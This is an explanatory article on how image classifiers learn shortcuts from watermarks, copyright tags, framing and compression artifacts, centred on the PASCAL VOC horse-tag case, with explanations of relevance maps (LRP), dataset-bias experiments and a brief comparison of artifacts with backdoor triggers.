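# Watermarks, overlaid text and image-acquisition artifacts as shortcuts in image classifiers

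## What an artifact shortcut is

An image classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 labelled photographs, recognised many of its horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had this tag. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) showed that erasing the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting it into a picture of a sports car made the classifier detect one. The classifier still had a high test score for horses, and the tag had been in the benchmark for almost a decade before anyone noticed it.

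A classifier is a program that gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list (horse, car, boat) and bases its answer on the scores. Developers train it on a training set of correctly labeled images, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers fit the labels, without ever specifying what makes a horse a horse. Then they measure its accuracy on a test set of images kept out of training. Many current classifiers are also built on an encoder, a network that has already learned from a very large collection to turn an image into a list of numbers. Every classifier built on an encoder can use whatever the encoder learned from that collection.

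Because labels are the only guidance, a classifier can use any feature that correlates with them. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) formally defines a spurious correlation. A task maps input features to a target, and the relevant features are those a model is supposed to use to solve it. A spurious correlation is any correlation, even a perfect one, between the target and a feature outside that relevant set. Some spurious correlations exist in the world. For example, waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds. Others exist only in a particular dataset. If the waterbird photographs in a dataset happen to bear a photographer's signature and the landbird photographs do not, the signature predicts the class only in that dataset.

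An artifact is a feature of an image that comes from its publication, capture, processing or storage and not from what the image depicts. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training and test data by using a feature unrelated to the intended task, and an artifact shortcut is one that uses an artifact. The PASCAL classifier's use of the signature was an artifact shortcut. The classifier also recognised boats by the water at the bottom of the picture, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane". This was a shortcut too, but not an artifact shortcut, because the water was part of the scene and boats are usually on water.

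A correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model will use it as a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a neural network on the same horse pictures, and its score barely changed when the tag was removed. It is also not always obvious which features count as unintended. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) point out that this depends on what people expect of the model. They found a classifier that used bare male torsos as evidence for "swimming trunks", and whether that is unintended is debatable. Using a copyright notice is more clearly unintended. But the same artifact can be a nuisance in one task and useful in another. The traces a camera leaves in the pixels can mislead a bird classifier, but they help a program tell photographs from generated images.

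### The horse Hans

Researchers often call this kind of success Clever Hans behaviour, meaning right answers for the wrong reason. Hans was a horse in Berlin who answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed in Hans's abilities, and in September 1904 a commission of thirteen men reported finding no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran systematic tests that autumn and published the full account in German in 1907.

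*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911, English edition) describes experiments in which the experimenters showed a horse, Hans, written numerals and varied whether the questioner could see them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8 per cent of 49 trials when nobody present did. In tests with large blinders, he was correct 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent when he could not. Hans was responding to the questioners' posture. They unknowingly bent forward slightly after putting a question, to watch the hoof, and jerked their heads slightly upward when the count reached the right number. Hans started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

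Pfungst then produced the movements on purpose. He asked for 13, stayed bent until he had counted 20, and got 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, straightened up at 14, and got 14.

The horse had found a real regularity. At an ordinary exhibition the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, so his head nearly always moved at the right tap. More exhibitions of the same kind would have strengthened Hans's reputation without revealing the cue. The explanation came from first removing the cue and then supplying it at the wrong moment. The equivalent for a classifier is an insertion and removal test, in which researchers add an artifact to images that lack it, or erase it from images that have it, and measure how the prediction changes. Adding the tag to the sports car image was an insertion test.

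The effect can arise without labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that it is widespread in unsupervised models. Unsupervised training also produces encoders for many later applications.

### Three kinds of artifact

Visible marks include source tags, which are text or logos naming the photographer, agency, shop or website an image came from. A source tag laid over the picture is a watermark. In ImageNet, a benchmark with more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Anders and colleagues found a cluster of garbage-truck pictures with the same watermark, and pictures of cartons with Chinese characters across the middle and a second, Latin-script watermark at the bottom right. In medical images, the marks include text burned into the scan and rulers placed beside skin lesions. The ruler is a borderline case because it was in front of the lens,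 but it was put there for the picture and isn't part of the lesion. The same is true of the metal token that technicians at some hospitals place in the field of an X-ray. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) cites a pneumonia classifier that could identify the hospital from such marks.

Artifacts in the framing are easier to overlook because people look at the middle of a picture. Anders and colleagues found grey borders around mountain bikes and rounded corners on some photographs of stoles. Adding the rounded corners to test images hardly affected accuracy, so not every such artifact has much effect on the model. The neural network that had ignored the horse tag did rely on a framing artifact. It accepted only square images, so its developers padded the photographs by repeating the pixels along the edge. For aeroplanes this produced strips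 of smooth blue, and the network learned to treat the strips as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding method strongly affected its output. The developers had introduced this artifact themselves when they prepared the data.

The lens, sensor and software that produce a photograph each leave slight regularities in its pixel values, mostly invisible to people. Medical scanners do the same. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, divide these into acquisition traces, fixed at the moment of capture (the camera's make and model, exposure, aperture, sensor sensitivity, focal length), and processing traces, left afterwards (JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and the interpolation method used for it). They tested 47 encoders and found that many retain this information. In one test, they saved each ImageNet picture with one of six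 compression settings and trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the encoder's output alone. With encoders trained on pairs of images and captions, the classifier could be right more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 17 per cent for guessing.

Some image encoders retain traces of the camera or file format even though nobody trained them to recognise either. A classifier could use these traces as a shortcut, but their presence doesn't show that it does.

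### Why ordinary testing misses it

Researchers usually make a test set by splitting one collection of images at random. This is fair in the sense that neither part is easier than the other, but it also spreads artifacts evenly between them. If 200 of 1,000 horse pictures carry a tag, and the pictures are split randomly into two equal halves, each half will have about 100 tagged pictures, seldom off by more than about a dozen. A classifier that has learned to rely on the tag in one half can therefore use it equally well on the other.

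To illustrate the mechanism, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three give the right answers on test images made in the same way, so a high score on those images doesn't show which one the network learned. The network had learned position, and when they moved the shapes around, its performance fell to the level of guessing.

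The same thing happens at full scale with an artifact people can't see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) defined 22 JPEG settings and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet class. They recompressed the training images so that a chosen share of each class had its assigned setting and the rest had a random one, then trained a standard network on each version. On test images recompressed by the same scheme, accuracy rose as the link between class and compression grew stronger. On the original test images, weak links did no noticeable harm, but strong ones lowered accuracy. A developer who ran only the first test would have concluded that training was improving.

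There was no second test for the horses. The classifier that used the tag had an average precision of 80.45 per cent on that class, and the network that did not use it had 81.60 per cent. Lapuschkin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two scores.

In practice, a shortcut is revealed when the classifier is tested on images from another source. The pneumonia classifier described by Geirhos and colleagues did well on scans from the hospitals it had been trained on and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. An artifact can also cause a false positive when it appears on an image of another class, as on the sports car. How much accuracy drops depends on how many images the classifier recognised by the artifact. If a fifth of the horse images have a tag, the classifier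 still needs another cue for the rest, and it may use several rules for one class. A modest drop on new data therefore doesn't prove that the shortcut was unimportant for the images it was used on.

### What a relevance map shows

A relevance map, also called an attribution map or heatmap, is a picture of the same shape as the input image that shows how much each pixel contributed to the classifier's score for one class. Typically, red or yellow marks pixels that raised the score, blue marks pixels that lowered it, and black marks pixels that made no difference.

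Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse-tag discovery, works backwards from a classifier's output score. It divides the score among the units in the layer below according to how much each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. In principle, the pixels' shares add up to the original score. Another family of maps instead measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) applied LRP to PASCAL VOC 2007, partly to look for flaws in the data. On one tagged photograph, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the other classifier's map was brightest in the lower left corner, over the tag.

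A map of this sort shows a location, which a person then has to interpret. This works well for a tag, because a viewer can see the text in the highlighted corner, but badly for compression or sharpening, which leave nothing recognisable at any particular spot. Some newer methods try to show more than location. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) breaks the image down into elements from a prepared dictionary, such as edges of a given angle and size, and divides the score among those elements instead of individual pixels. Either kind of map only suggests a shortcut, which then has to be tested by inserting or removing the artifact.

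### Artifacts and backdoors

In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a mark, called a trigger, in training data so that a model will later respond to it. The trigger may look exactly like an artifact, but the two differ in how the marked images are labelled. Anders and colleagues compared them on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, using a 3×3-pixel grey patch. For the artifact, they put the patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images and left the labels alone. For the backdoor, they put it on a tenth of all images and relabelled all of those as aeroplanes.

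In the first dataset, the artifact patch always appears next to a real aeroplane, so the network could learn to recognize aeroplanes without it. In the second, the backdoor patch appears on a ship labelled "aeroplane". Nothing else in the image supports that label, so the network has to learn to rely on the patch over the ship. An artifact therefore tends to influence the model less than a backdoor does, and it is harder to detect. One method identified the backdoored images perfectly but did barely better than chance on the artifact.

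Intent alone does not distinguish the two, since the researchers planted both patches. People also deliberately add artifacts to datasets to study shortcuts, and they leave the labels correct. (Model watermarking, a technique for proving who owns a model, also uses such correlations deliberately. Despite its name, it has little in common with a photographer's watermark.) Adversarial examples differ even more from shortcuts, because each alteration is computed to make the model fail on one particular image and generally has no effect on others.

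An ordinary artifact stays in the training images, which are correctly labeled, so anyone trying to find the problem can look for it there. A backdoor trigger is usually no longer in the dataset once training is over.

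## How source marks come to coincide with classes, and why training uses them

The copyright tag on the PASCAL horse pictures was already on the photographs when they were collected, and it became associated with horses because of how people usually build image datasets. They draw up a list of classes, query a photo site or search engine for each class, download the results, and ask annotators to confirm that the object is in the picture. Each class therefore has its own sources. If a source marks its pictures, and provides many pictures of one class and few of the others, its mark becomes a clue to that class.

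### Filling a class

The organisers of PASCAL VOC 2007 took all their photographs from Flickr. Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues list the keywords they used for each of the 20 classes in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*. For horses these included "dressage", "steeplechase", "thoroughbred", "paddock" and "farrier". A program searched Flickr for 100,000 matches to a keyword, downloaded one at random with its metadata, and moved on to another keyword, until it had 500,000 pictures. The organisers removed duplicates and near-duplicates. Annotators then looked through 44,269 of the remaining pictures and labelled 9,963.

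To limit bias, the organisers wanted photographs by ordinary users, because vision researchers tend to put the object large and well lit in the middle. They also automated the download so that no researcher's taste would affect the selection. They later found that the dataset had too many Christmas trees, because Flickr returned recent pictures first and the download took place in January. They added a random date to the next year's queries.

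Nothing limited how many pictures could come from one photographer. Someone who covers riding competitions may upload hundreds of pictures that match "dressage" or "equestrian" and hardly any that match "sofa". Removing near-duplicates doesn't help, because these are different photographs. The whole dataset has only 561 horse pictures, so about 110 tagged ones would make up a fifth of the class, and one or two active accounts could supply that many.

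ImageNet's developers used several search engines. As Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, an engine would return only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so the developers varied the queries. They added words from broader categories ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Then they paid online workers to check each picture against a definition of the class. In a sample of 1,500 test images, only five had a wrong label. But the workers checked only whether the object was there, so they would have accepted a photograph of a carton with a shop's name printed across it. The Chinese queries may explain the Chinese characters that Anders and colleagues found on ImageNet's carton pictures, since a search for cartons in Chinese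 will tend to bring up Chinese shops. The developers gathered the competition's validation and test pictures in the same way, so those pictures probably have similar marks.

LAION's images come with captions instead of classes. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) describes the dataset as two billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies large parts of the web. LAION's developers kept the pairs in which the text matched the image according to CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images. The captions serve as labels, and marks can coincide with words in a caption just as they do with classes. Stojnić and colleagues mention that LAION's pictures of cardboard boxes commonly have watermarks too.

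In all three collections, a mark appears on some of the images in a class. The link between mark and class is much stronger when each class comes from an entirely different source, as in some COVID-19 X-ray datasets.

### Parents and children from one photograph

Sometimes the way a dataset is built creates the mark. Kinship benchmarks test whether a program can tell from pictures of two faces that the people are parent and child. The easiest way to get a related pair is to crop both faces from one family photograph, then swap in a face from another picture to make an unrelated pair. As a result, only the faces in related pairs share lighting, background, blur, colour tone and camera noise.

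Dawson, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *From Same Photo*, measured how well a program could detect kinship from this cue alone. They searched for group photographs of people unlikely to be related, using phrases such as "business meeting" and "school students", and found 24,827 photographs containing about 914,000 pairs of faces. They used these to train a network to decide whether two faces came from the same photograph, then tested it on five kinship benchmarks, counting "same photograph" as "related" and adjusting only the cut-off score.

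On KinFaceW-II, where half the pairs are related, the network was right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 82.0 per cent for published kinship models and 74.0 per cent for people. It scored 88.6 per cent on TSKinFace, about 77 per cent on KinFaceW-I and Cornell KinFace, and its lowest score, 58.6 per cent, on Families in the Wild. According to the *Survey on the Analysis and Modeling of Visual Kinship* (2020), the developers of that dataset had taken the same-photograph problem into account when they designed it.

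Since the network had trained on colleagues and classmates, its training did not reward learning family resemblance. Its score on KinFaceW-II therefore shows that the cue is almost enough to solve the benchmark. The score doesn't prove that any of the published models used the cue, although Dawson and colleagues think it likely. They also cite an earlier critique that reported similar results on the two KinFaceW datasets by comparing only the average colours of the two crops.

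The shortcut depended as much on the unrelated pairs as on the related ones. If the developers had also cropped each unrelated pair from a single photograph, of wedding guests for example, a shared photograph would have been a poor clue to kinship. In an ordinary classifier, the other classes matter in the same way, and the horse tag was a useful clue only because it was rare in them.

### Telling datasets apart

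Sources also differ in ways that people hardly notice, and researchers have measured this by training classifiers to identify the dataset a picture came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple linear classifier on 1,000 pictures from each of 12 datasets. It was right for 39 per cent of new pictures, compared with 8 per cent for guessing. When they used only cropped cars from five datasets, it was right for 61 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Some of the differences were easy to see, since one dataset tended to show cars from the side and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

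Liu and He repeated the experiment with three much larger collections that should be harder to tell apart: YFCC (from Flickr), CC (captioned pictures from the web) and DataComp (from Common Crawl). They trained a network on a million pictures from each and tested it on 10,000 others from each. It identified the right collection 84.7 per cent of the time, against 33.3 for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent. Even a tiny network with 7,000 parameters got 72.4. As a control, Liu and He trained a network to tell apart three random sets drawn from a single collection. It did no better than guessing on new pictures, so the high scores in the main experiment reflect real differences between the collections.

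Researchers disagree about what the differences are. Liu and He added noise and blur to the pictures, and accuracy stayed above 75 per cent, which they took as evidence that the network was using more than low-level traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring*, argue that the network mostly used the original size of the picture. Pictures must be resized to a single size before they enter a network, and resizing leaves traces that depend on the original size. They gave three trained networks textures with no content, 100 pixels square, a size common in DataComp, and the networks assigned between 75 and 83 per cent of them to DataComp. When they retrained the networks on pictures first shrunk to 112 pixels and then enlarged, accuracy fell from about 85 per cent to about 70.

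The textures are strong evidence that the networks use size. The resizing result is weaker evidence, because shrinking a picture to 112 pixels also removes scene detail. The datasets also differ in content. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had a model describe each picture in words and trained a classifier on the descriptions alone. The classifier identified the right dataset 64 per cent of the time with short descriptions and 66 per cent with long ones. YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has more digital graphics.

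Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that these differences in content are small. They grouped the pictures by an encoder's output, without using the dataset labels, and the groups matched the datasets only 47 per cent of the time. But the groups reflect the largest differences among pictures, which need not be the differences between datasets. A linear classifier trained on the same encoder's output identified the dataset correctly 67 per cent of the time.

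When most of a class's images come from one source, they can share that source's image sizes and compression as well as its logos. Even a very small network can use some of these features to distinguish the class from others.

### What a tag is worth to a classifier

How much a classifier gains from using a tag depends on how well it can recognise the object without the tag.

Suppose half the pictures show horses, and the tag appears on 20 per cent of the horse pictures and 0.1 per cent of the others. A single number, s, the object evidence, summarizes everything the classifier can detect about the animal itself. It is normally distributed with variance v, around +1 for horses and −1 for other pictures. When v is small, the two groups hardly overlap. Within each class, the tag is independent of s.

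The best possible classifier adds up contributions to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of "horse" divided by the probability of "not horse". The object evidence contributes ((s + 1)² − (s − 1)²)/2v, which simplifies to 2s/v. The tag's presence contributes ln(0.2/0.001), or 5.3, which strongly favors "horse", while its absence contributes ln(0.8/0.999), or −0.22, which barely changes the total.

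Now take a typical picture without a horse, with s = −1, and paste the tag onto it:

| Variance v | Accuracy from object evidence alone | "Horse" probability without the tag | "Horse" probability with the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 10% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.03% | 6% |

Both classifiers give the tag the same weight, 5.3. That is enough to outweigh the object evidence when v = 1, where that evidence contributes −2, but not when v = 0.25, where it contributes −8. The first classifier is vulnerable because its evidence about the animal is weak.

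The two PASCAL classifiers may be an example. They scored about the same on horses, so the one that hardly used the tag presumably got more information from the rest of the picture.

Horses are rarer in PASCAL, where they appear in 561 of 9,963 pictures, than in this example. That lowers every log-odds by 2.8. With v = 1, pasting the tag onto a typical non-horse picture would then raise the predicted probability of a horse from 0.6 per cent to 62 per cent, which is still enough for the classifier to label it a horse.

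Erasing the tag has less effect than pasting it on. With v = 1 and equally common classes, erasing it from a typical horse picture (s = +1) lowers the probability of "horse" from 99.9 per cent to 86 per cent, so the answer stays the same. The answer depends on the tag only for unclear horse pictures, which is also why the tag adds so little to the test score. When v = 1, using the tag as well as object evidence raises accuracy from 84.1 per cent to 85.8 per cent, and training rewards even a gain this small.

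### Simple features first

Stojnić and colleagues, summing up earlier work, write that networks tend to rely on a simple feature even when a more informative one is available but harder to learn. A tag is simple in this sense because it looks much the same every time, whereas horses vary in colour, pose and size.

Training makes this worse because, with the usual objective, a picture's effect on the network's score is proportional to the error, meaning how far the probability of the correct class falls short of 1. Take an unclear horse picture with s = −1 and v = 1. Without the tag, the classifier gives it a 10 per cent chance of being a horse, so the error is 0.9 and the picture has a strong effect on how the network learns to recognise horses. With the tag, the error is 0.04. Once a network has learned to use the tag, the unclear tagged pictures have almost no further effect, even though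 it could have learned the most about horses from them.

Compression traces are also easy to pick up. Stojnić and colleagues, in their experiments linking classes to JPEG settings, tested how well the setting could be predicted from each of the network's five successive blocks of layers. In all the networks, prediction was good after the second block. In a network trained on the original ImageNet pictures, it got worse in the last blocks, while in one trained on strongly linked pictures it kept improving. The link in the training data therefore determined whether the later layers kept the information.

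Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, used this tendency to try to stop others from training classifiers on published pictures. They watermarked each picture with a number for its class, in half-transparent handwritten digits, and varied the handwriting from picture to picture. The labels were correct and the objects remained visible. When they trained a standard network on the marked pictures and tested it on clean ones, the best accuracy fell from above 70 per cent to below 40 on CIFAR-10, and from above 50 per cent to below 30 on ImageNet.

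These watermarks were on every picture and identified the class perfectly, so the results are closer to a worst case than to the effect of a tag on a fifth of one class. Evtimov and colleagues also tried a less conspicuous mark, a fixed pattern of bright dots for each class. On CIFAR-10 it changed an average of only 22 of each picture's 3,072 values, and the best accuracy was again no more than 40 per cent. Evidently, a consistent mark can disrupt training without covering much of the picture.

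### Checking where pictures came from

Developers can look for such marks before training, starting by recording each picture's source: the web address, the account that uploaded it, the query that found it, and any camera data in the file. Counting sources by class then shows whether, for example, one account supplied a fifth of the horse pictures. For PASCAL, this check could start with the metadata that the organisers downloaded with every picture. But people repost pictures under other names, and many files no longer contain their camera data. Stojnić and colleagues found camera data for only about 40 million of the roughly two billion pictures in a version of LAION. Developers also can't use source records to find a mark that many unrelated suppliers share.

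If developers have recorded the source of each picture, they can split the data by source, putting all of one photographer's or website's pictures into either the training set or the test set. A classifier then can't raise its test score by recognising a photographer from the training set. Splitting by photographer fails when several photographers sell through one agency and their pictures all have the agency's logo. A class with a single supplier can't be split by source at all, but trying to do so reveals the problem.

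A test on pictures from an outside source goes further, because it changes everything about the source at once. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on six datasets in turn. Average precision, which is higher when pictures with cars are ranked above those without, averaged 53.4 per cent on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5 per cent on the others. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (2024) treats such a drop as an indication of bias. The drop doesn't show which bias is responsible, since a classifier trained on side views of cars will also do badly on front views. The outside source may also have the same marks. DataComp and LAION both come from Common Crawl, so neither is really an outside source for the other.

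An outside test can show almost no sign that a classifier relies on the horse tag if none of the test pictures have the tag. In the example with v = 1, the classifier that relies on the tag gets 84.0 per cent of these pictures right, and one that ignores tags gets 84.1 per cent. The tag causes errors on tagged pictures of other things, and this test has none.

The remaining check is to count text, borders, picture sizes and compression settings in each class and compare the results. Developers can measure how strongly each setting is associated with the class using a statistic such as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1. Dawson and colleagues similarly recommend running a same-photograph detector on all the pairs in a kinship dataset, then either removing the cue or making it equally common among related and unrelated pairs.

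Looking through a random sample of each class can reveal visible marks. If a fifth of a class's pictures carry a tag, about ten in a sample of 50 will have it. But a sample that size will miss a mark found on 1 per cent of pictures about 60 per cent of the time, and 50 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes already means looking at 50,000. People also count only the marks they think to look for, and they can't see compression traces. Even if a mark is much more common in one class, testing whether the trained model relies on it still requires inserting and removing the mark.

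## The copyright tag in PASCAL VOC horse pictures

Nobody counted the copyright tags in PASCAL VOC 2007 before it became a benchmark. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues found them in *Analyzing Classifiers* while comparing how much two kinds of classifier use an object's surroundings. Lapuschkin and colleagues studied the same two classifiers again in 2019 and added the sports car test.

### The two classifiers

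The classifier that used the tag was a Fisher vector model, a design that was common in image recognition before neural networks became dominant. It shrinks a photograph to at most 480 pixels on the longer side, converts it to greyscale, and divides it into thousands of small overlapping patches. For each patch it computes a local descriptor, a list of 128 numbers recording the direction and strength of the edges there. It then compresses each descriptor to 80 numbers.

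The classifier then compares each descriptor with 256 bell-shaped clusters, each with its own mean and variance. The researchers obtained these clusters by fitting a Gaussian mixture model to descriptors from the training pictures. For each cluster, the classifier calculates how strongly the descriptor belongs to it, how far the descriptor lies from the mean, and how its squared distance from the mean compares with the variance. Averaging these values over all the patches gives the Fisher vector, which has 256 × (1 + 2 × 80) = 41,216 numbers.

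An average over the whole picture contains no information about position. The model therefore computes a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas (the whole picture, three horizontal strips and four quarters) and joins them into one list of about 330,000 numbers. It takes the square root of each number's absolute value, keeps the sign, and rescales the list. Each of the 20 classes has its own linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. If the score is above zero, the model predicts that the class is present.

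The other classifier was a neural network supplied with the software package Caffe and already trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The researchers gave it 20 new outputs and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on photographs from the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC. They shrank each photograph to 256 pixels on the longer side, padded it to a square, cut out five overlapping 227-pixel squares, and added a mirror image of each, which produced 115,300 training squares. They trained the Fisher vector model on the 2007 edition and tested both models on that edition.

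### How LRP divides up a score

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP by a conservation rule. A unit's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the units above it. If every unit passes on exactly what it has, the total is the same in every layer:

score = total relevance in the top layer = … = total relevance of the pixels

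This rule alone doesn't guarantee a sensible map. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input gets a share of the score proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. The total is correct, but every input gets the same sign as the score, so when the "horse" score is positive, nothing in the picture can count against "horse". LRP therefore also needs a rule for dividing each unit's relevance.

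In a simple example, a unit has two inputs. The first has the value 2 and a weight of 1.5, so it contributes 3. The second has the value 1 and a weight of −2, so it contributes −2. The sum, z, is 1, and the unit has a relevance of R = 1 to pass down. The simplest rule gives each input its contribution divided by z, times R. The first input gets 3 and the second gets −2, which add up to 1. The second share is negative because that input lowered the sum.

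This rule works poorly when the contributions nearly cancel. If the second contribution were −2.9, the sum would be 0.1 and the shares would be 30 and −29. They would still add up to 1, but values that large would obscure the rest of the map.

The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero. With zᵢ for the contribution of input i, its share is

Rᵢ = zᵢ / (z + ε × sign(z)) × R

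where ε is a positive number chosen in advance. Some relevance disappears as a result. With ε = 1, the shares in the first example are 1.5 and −1, which add up to only 0.5.

The alpha-beta rule instead treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = (α × zᵢ⁺ / z⁺ − β × zᵢ⁻ / z⁻) × R, with α − β = 1

Here z⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions, z⁻ is the sum of the negative ones, and zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ are the positive and negative parts of input i's contribution. Some papers write β with the opposite sign. With α = 2 and β = 1, the first input gets 2 and the second gets −1, no matter how closely the contributions cancel.

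| Rule | Shares for contributions 3 and −2 | Shares for contributions 3 and −2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple proportion | 3 and −2 | 30 and −29 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 1.5 and −1 | 2.73 and −2.64 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |

Most units also add a constant, called a bias, to their sum. The bias can absorb relevance too, so in practice the pixels' total only approximates the score. The choice of rule also changes the map, because α and β determine how much the evidence against a class counts. For the neural network, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the alpha-beta rule with the values in the table.

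### From a Fisher vector to the pixels

LRP was originally for neural networks and some older classifiers, and Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues extended it to Fisher vectors. First, it gives each number in the Fisher vector a relevance equal to the number's value times its weight, plus an equal share of the linear classifier's constant. Second, the epsilon rule divides that relevance among the descriptors according to how much each one contributed to the number. Third, it spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch.

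For example, suppose one number has a relevance of 0.6 and only two descriptors contribute to it, in the ratio 3 to 1. If we ignore ε, the first descriptor gets 0.45 and the second gets 0.15. If the first descriptor's patch is 16 pixels square, each of its 256 pixels gets about 0.0018. A pixel belongs to many overlapping patches, and its final relevance is the sum of the amounts it gets from all of them.

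The even spread makes these maps blurrier than the network's. They can show that a corner of the picture mattered, but not which letters in it. To check that the maps reflected the classifier at all, the researchers replaced parts of the pictures' descriptors with random ones, starting with the most relevant. The score fell faster than when they replaced the parts in random order.

### What the maps showed

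The network's average precision, averaged over the 20 classes, was 72.12 per cent, against 59.99 for the older Fisher vector model. For sheep, the gap was 24 points. The maps suggested that this was because the Fisher vector model responded to the texture of the wool and to the grass, while the network followed the animal's outline. For horses, the gap was only about one point (81.60 against 80.45), so the scores might have led a reader to conclude that the Fisher vector model was unusually good at recognising horses.

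After one horse picture led the researchers to the copyright tag, they averaged each model's relevance maps over a random sample of horse pictures. The neural network's average map was brightest near the middle, while the Fisher vector model's was brightest along the bottom and in the bottom-left corner, where the tags are. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the Fisher vector model relied on the hurdles.

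The tags went unnoticed for so long partly because few people would look through all 9,963 photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that anyone who did was paying attention to the objects.

Similar scores alone are not a warning sign. The two classifiers also scored within a point of each other on chairs and sofas, where both relied heavily on the surrounding room.

Both studies also measured the use of surroundings with an outside-inside relevance ratio. PASCAL's annotators had drawn a box around each object, which makes it possible to compare the two areas:

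μ = average relevance per pixel outside the box / average relevance per pixel inside it

The 2019 study counts only pixels with positive relevance. A ratio near zero means that the classifier used mainly the object, and a ratio above 1 means that a typical pixel outside the box mattered more than one inside. *Analyzing Classifiers* gives the average ratio for each class, including these five:

| Class | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
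|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Boats have a high ratio because of the water around them. In the Fisher vector model, seven of the 20 classes had a higher ratio than horses, so looking for the highest ratio would not have revealed the tag. One reason the ratio for horses isn't higher is that only a fifth of the horse pictures have a tag. If the ratio averaged 1.2 for those pictures and 0.2 for the others, the class average would be 0.40, as in the table. The ratio also can't distinguish an artifact from a hurdle, since both are outside the bounding box.

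### Removing and adding the tag

Removing the tag made the Fisher vector model miss the horse. The relevance in the corner of its map disappeared, and the rest of the map did not change. The network's prediction and map hardly changed, which suggests that the edit did not damage the picture of the horse itself, since such damage should have lowered the network's score too.

In the insertion test, Lapuschkin and colleagues placed the sports car on a green meadow. The model detected a horse only when they added the copyright tag, and the map was then brightest over the tag.

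Grass is common in horse pictures, so the meadow may have brought the score close to the threshold before the tag was added. The test shows that the tag can push the score over the threshold on a picture with no horse in it, but not that it would do so on a picture of a car in a city street.

### Why the network ignored the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues give several reasons for the difference, beginning with how the Fisher vector model divides up a picture. Each area has its own set of numbers, so the linear classifier can give a large weight to a pattern in the bottom-left quarter and ignore the same pattern elsewhere. A tag that covers 1 per cent of a picture covers 4 per cent of its quarter, so it influences that quarter's average four times as much as the whole picture's. The square root then raises small values relative to large ones, so a number that was a hundredth of another becomes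 a tenth of it.

*Analyzing Classifiers* also points to the data each classifier had learned from. The Fisher vector model was trained only on PASCAL VOC 2007, which is small and not very varied. The network had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses, so it could recognise the animals before it was trained on any PASCAL photographs. Fine-tuning mostly had to connect what it had learned to the new list of classes. The paper adds that a more accurate model needs context less, and that deep networks favour combinations of natural image features over something like copyright text.

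Resolution may matter as well. *Analyzing Classifiers* suggests that the network ignored the sheep's wool partly because its input was too coarse to show the texture. The same should apply to small print. Lettering 10 pixels high in a picture 480 pixels wide is only about 5 pixels high when the picture is shrunk to 256 pixels wide.

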